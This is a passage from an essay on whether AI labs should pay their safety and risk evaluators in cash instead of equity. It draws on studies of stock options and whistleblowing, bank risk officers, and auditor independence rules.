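| Pay safety staff much less than others | Pushes people who can do either job towards capabilities |
| Keep paying equity, but expect safety staff to refuse it | Has the same effect, and falls only on the conscientious |

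Scholl proposes that labs pay risk evaluators in cash instead of equity. Carlsmith objects to paying safety staff less because many strong researchers are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money. If equity makes up two-thirds of a researcher's pay, refusing it cuts their pay by two-thirds. This is a good reason not to demand that individuals refuse equity, but it doesn't apply if a lab replaces the equity with enough cash.

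An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion had pledged half of their equity to charity and doubted that the rest affected their decisions much. They could hardly remember thinking about their equity when they argued for something that would cost the company money. A reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical, but thought that other pressures were far stronger, including their social circle, a secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of having inside knowledge. If that is right, the employee would be nearly as biased on a cash salary.

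### Cash and its alternatives

The hypothetical researcher has $2.5 million of equity that would vest over the next three years, and a 10% chance of being dismissed for objecting to a release. A rival lab would offer the same salary plus $1.5 million over those three years, while a nonprofit would only match the salary. The table compares the expected cost of objecting under five pay arrangements. The three cash arrangements assume that the researcher has already sold any vested shares.

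| Pay besides salary | Share-price loss | Dismissal loss if a rival lab hires the researcher | Dismissal loss if only a nonprofit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, as now | $20,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| $2.5 million in cash, on the old vesting schedule | $0 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| $1.5 million in cash, paid monthly | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| The same, plus up to $500,000 in severance | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
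| Equity that vests in full after a safety dispute | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |

Paying cash on the old vesting schedule reduces the researcher's loss from dismissal by only $20,000, because the researcher still forfeits whatever has not vested. Paying cash monthly works better because the salary stays close to what other labs pay. The researcher's unvested equity is worth more than a rival's offer because the share price rose after the grant, and a cash salary does not rise with the share price. But a researcher whom no other lab will hire would still lose a lot if dismissed.

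Guaranteed severance would soften that loss. In the table, it makes up for a year of lost pay and stops if the researcher finds an equally well-paid job. The guarantee would have to cover dismissals for alleged misconduct, at least until someone independent had checked the facts. Otherwise, managers could cancel it by alleging misconduct. Researchers also shouldn't have to promise silence to receive severance, a condition that Anthropic's severance agreements used to contain.

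Accelerated vesting would let people who leave over safety keep their whole grant. It would remove the fear of forfeiture if it covered dismissal as well as resignation. But a researcher with an offer from a rival lab could gain $1.5 million by falsely claiming to leave over safety. A lab would need an independent panel to decide which disputes were genuine, and OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026 show how hard that can be. Vesting only the next year's shares would reduce the incentive to make false claims.

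In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what the trust holds. This adds little for an evaluator who puts in lab shares, because they know the shares are there until the trustee sells them, and a lock-up can delay the sale. Requiring evaluators to sell as soon as they can would be simpler. At Anthropic, staff who switched to cash today might have to wait until November 2027 to sell the last of their shares.

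Recusal takes a decision away from people with a conflict of interest. It works well on a medical panel where only a few members have ties to a drug company. At a lab, almost everyone who understands the model owns shares, so the decision would have to go to outsiders such as Anthropic's trustees, who would rely on those same shareholders for information.

Disclosure is the easiest option, but it doesn't change anyone's incentives. Before Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic, he explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* why his wife, Anthropic's president, had no immediate plan to give up all her equity. He wrote that it carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, whatever she owned. He took a role without authority over grants. He was right that selling the shares would not have made him neutral,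 and paying him in cash would not have done so either.

None of these arrangements stops an evaluator from wanting a promotion or a job at another lab. Paying in cash would make the most difference for senior people. It would remove about 90% of the hypothetical head of safety's expected loss, compared with 7% of the researcher's, but no salary could replace an Anthropic founder's $20 billion of shares.

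### Stock options and whistleblowing

Nobody has compared evaluators paid in cash with evaluators paid in equity at AI labs. The nearest evidence comes from companies accused of misreporting their finances. Ordinary employees with stock options at these companies had a reason to keep quiet, because misreporting usually keeps the share price higher, so their options gained value while it continued.

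*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies accused of misreporting granted more stock options to ordinary staff while the misreporting was going on. The study examined 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. According to Columbia Business School's *Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), the comparison group was all the companies in a large database of executive pay that faced no such allegation.

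Posner (2016), writing for the law firm Cooley, reports that the accused companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 1.62% in the comparison group. Among the accused companies, those with a whistleblower had granted less.

| Accused companies | Options granted during the misreporting | Options that employees held |
|---|---|---|
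| An employee blew the whistle | 1.37% of shares | 3.47% of shares |
| No employee did | 2.44% of shares | 6.14% of shares |

These are large differences, but the options may not have caused the silence. The accused companies were already granting 2.17% before the misreporting began, so most of their gap with the comparison group predates it. Companies that depend on a high share price may both grant more options and be more tempted to misreport. Call and colleagues conceded that their evidence was circumstantial, because they could not observe why anyone spoke up or stayed silent. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan made the same criticism and called the findings puzzling in several respects. The sample also leaves out any misreporting that never led to a lawsuit.

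Even if options kept people quiet, the study doesn't show how. Employees may have feared that the share price would fall, or that they would lose both their jobs and their unvested options. Paying cash would ease only the first fear. Shivaram Rajgopal himself blamed fear of dismissal for the silence of staff at the bank Wells Fargo, where 5,300 employees were involved in a scandal.

Other studies mostly agree that stock can make people less willing to report wrongdoing, though in theory it could do the opposite. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud early, so employees with stock should want to report it. But it also cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) in which stock that people were free to sell reduced whistleblowing. This fits the audit committee experiments, in which short-term stakes did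 the most harm.

*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies did more to flatter their profits when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options. They did this more by changing business decisions, such as the timing of spending, than by adjusting the accounts. The link was weaker at companies that were monitored more closely. A lab that keeps paying its evaluators in stock could therefore reduce the harm by letting outsiders check their work.

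### The standing of bank risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer is a closer match for a lab's head of safety than a whistleblower is, because both are employed to stop colleagues from taking profitable but dangerous risks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines whether banks with more powerful risk officers were safer. It scores 72 large US banking groups on six measures, including whether the group had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and two measures of the board's risk committee.

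They mainly measured a bank's risk by its average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, typically 4.7% a day. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a loss 5.4% to 13.2% smaller the following year, or about 4.1% to 4.4% a day instead of 4.7%. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

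A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, in which case the officer would have caused little of the reduction. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not fully explain the pattern, but they admitted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

A change in the law allowed a better test of cause and effect. After 2010, US banking groups with at least $10 billion of assets had to set up a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It first compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. It then compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.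 Neither comparison showed that a committee or an officer reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

The two studies are compatible, because a bank can appoint a risk officer and then ignore them. The officer's power seems to matter more than the title. This suggests that a lab's evaluator would achieve little without the power to stop a release, even if paid in cash. It also suggests caution about lower pay, since high pay relative to the chief executive's was one of the signs of a powerful risk officer. High pay may reflect power without creating it, but a lab that paid its head of safety a tenth of what other executives earn would signal to its staff that the job is unimportant.

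Neither study compared cash pay with stock pay. Ellul and Yerramilli excluded stock and options from their measure of the risk officer's pay because they were using pay to measure the officer's rank.

### What auditors and bank staff may own

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), accountants are not independent if they, their firm or their immediate family have any direct investment in the company they audit, including shares, bonds and options. The SEC, the US securities regulator, applies this rule to the audit team and everyone in its chain of command. The rule covers investments of any size, even if they are disclosed.

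The auditor rule also covers later jobs. Under the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, an accounting firm generally loses its independence if a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reports, unless a year has passed before the next audit begins. This penalizes both the firm and its client, so both have a reason to enforce the wait. If a similar rule applied to AI, a lab that hired an evaluator from METR onto its risk team could not present METR's next assessment as independent.

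These rules could apply to outside evaluators almost unchanged. They would be stricter than the evaluators' own standards, which do not stop individuals from owning a lab's shares. They are a weaker precedent for a lab's own staff, because companies may pay their in-house accountants in stock. Directors on the audit committee may also own company stock, even though they appoint and pay the auditor.

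In 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, adopted the principle that banks' own risk-control staff must have authority and be paid independently of the business areas they oversee. A risk officer who supervises a trading desk should therefore not get a bonus based on the desk's profits. But the principle doesn't forbid owning the bank's shares. The FSB's *Compensation Practices* explains that the principles are meant to tie employees' incentives to the bank's long-term profitability, with pay that reflects how long risks take to appear.

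A trading desk may earn only a small part of a large bank's profits, so shares in the bank give the desk's supervisor only a weak financial interest in the desk. Alphabet shares similarly give Google DeepMind's staff only a weak interest in DeepMind. But models are the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so an evaluator who owns shares in either company has pay that depends on the activity under review. The reasoning behind the bank rule therefore supports paying these evaluators in cash, even though the rule's wording does not require it.

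A ban on owning shares would leave more room for other kinds of pressure at an AI lab than it does in auditing. Auditors work to detailed accounting standards and can usually find a similar job at another firm, while AI evaluators still disagree about what counts as a dangerous result and have few possible employers.

### Whether any lab has adopted it

No frontier lab appears to have adopted Scholl's proposal. The closest arrangements apply to people who oversee a company, such as Anthropic's trustees and, under OpenAI's 2019 rules, most of its directors.

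Competition for staff helps explain the lack of interest. A lab that acted alone would be asking its evaluators to give up gains that every rival offers, and it would get little credit because the public seldom asks how safety staff are paid. A law covering every lab would remove that disadvantage, but it would have to define who counts as a risk evaluator, and labs could avoid it by giving the real decisions to someone with a different title.

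A lab could start by letting new safety staff choose between stock and a somewhat larger sum in cash, paid monthly. Those who chose cash would have less money at stake when they judged the next model. Their choice would not prove that they were more principled, since they might expect the shares to fall.
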